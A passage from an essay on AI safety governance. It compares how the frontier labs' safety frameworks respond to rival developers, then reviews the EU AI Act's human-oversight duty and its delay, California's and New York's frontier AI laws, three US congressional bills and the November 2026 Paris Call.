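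For the erosion argument, the pledge's main weakness was that Anthropic could amend it. Shaw's policy on train crews at Norfolk Southern had the same weakness, and the unions later sought a contract instead. A company may hold more firmly to a restraint it has already imposed than to a promise about the future. In the week Anthropic dropped the pledge, it refused to give up its limits on military use of its models, despite pressure from the Pentagon. Mowshowitz likewise expects more from a stand a company takes now than from one it promises to take later.

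### Rivals in OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Anthropic's two best-known competitors also take other developers' conduct into account. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer produces a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer.

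The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. Whether Google adopts them may depend on whether other developers do.

OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has acted, as Anthropic's did in 2024. Google's can apply before a rival acts and requires no announcement. Anthropic's current policy is closer to Google's because it makes stronger safeguards depend on what other developers do. OpenAI's condition that it stay safer than the careless rival gives limited protection, because a company can meet it and still be dangerous if the rival is very careless.

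All three companies thus consider how widely a safeguard applies when arguing for keeping it. But a voluntary pact among them might not be enough. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would see any pause as an opportunity. They would gain from others' restraint without restraining themselves, as the three firms outside the pact did in the automation model.

### The European duty of human oversight

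Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and resist the tendency to trust it too readily. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and halt it with a stop button or similar control. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority.

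This duty is weaker than a requirement to keep a human in the loop, because most systems may act without waiting for approval. The main exception is software that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Article 14 also doesn't require a manual fallback. For example, a bank could put a stop button on its credit-scoring system even if none of its staff could still assess a loan by hand.

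The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. The content of the duty has not changed for stand-alone systems, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026).

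EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the amendment goes beyond a delay for industrial machinery and exempts it from direct application of the AI Act. The European Commission can add requirements for AI under the separate law on machinery, so human oversight of these systems will depend on what the Commission requires.

Politicians did cite competitiveness. When negotiators reached a deal in May, the representative of Cyprus, which then chaired the EU Council, said the deal would strengthen the EU's "overall competitiveness", according to CoinGeek's *EU lawmakers agree provisional deal on simplified AI rules*. In a statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Parliament's side spoke of making it easier to build AI in Europe. There was also a practical reason for the delay, since companies were still waiting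 for the technical standards that would tell them how to comply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the final vote of 423 to 57 with 174 abstentions, says the delay was meant to prevent legal uncertainty.

None of these statements identified human oversight as the expensive part or named a foreign rival that had gained by doing without it. The Act also binds foreign companies that sell in the market it covers, as China's rule on door handles does.

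The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave more time. If she is right, competitive pressure has delayed the duty but hardly weakened it. The EU could delay it again, as it postponed its market-risk rules for banks more than once.

### What California and New York require

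California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

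SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own published framework, but the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company could remove a pledge to pause in this way. Anthropic meets its legal obligations with a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Neither state requires a developer to pause or to keep a person in charge of a system.

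### Bills in Congress and the Paris Call

Three proposals in the US Congress would do more, though none had become law by early December 2026. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stricter state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in what they demand of developers:

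- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican supporter, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from a model's unintended actions. The government could also limit how fast models' capabilities grow, but most of the measures would start only after 18 months.

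Schiff's bill would replace part of Anthropic's 2023 pledge with a legal rule that also binds its American competitors. But requiring approval before release would not by itself stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, both of which the pledge covered. The SAFE AI Act's power to limit capabilities comes closer to a pause. Neither measure could directly stop a Chinese developer from training a model in China.

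An international agreement could reach further, but the latest one requires little. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They agreed to warn each other of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no shared limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so OpenAI and Anthropic still face major competitors outside the agreement. Even if those four had signed, the agreement would have restrained them little, because a developer can meet its terms without delaying any models.
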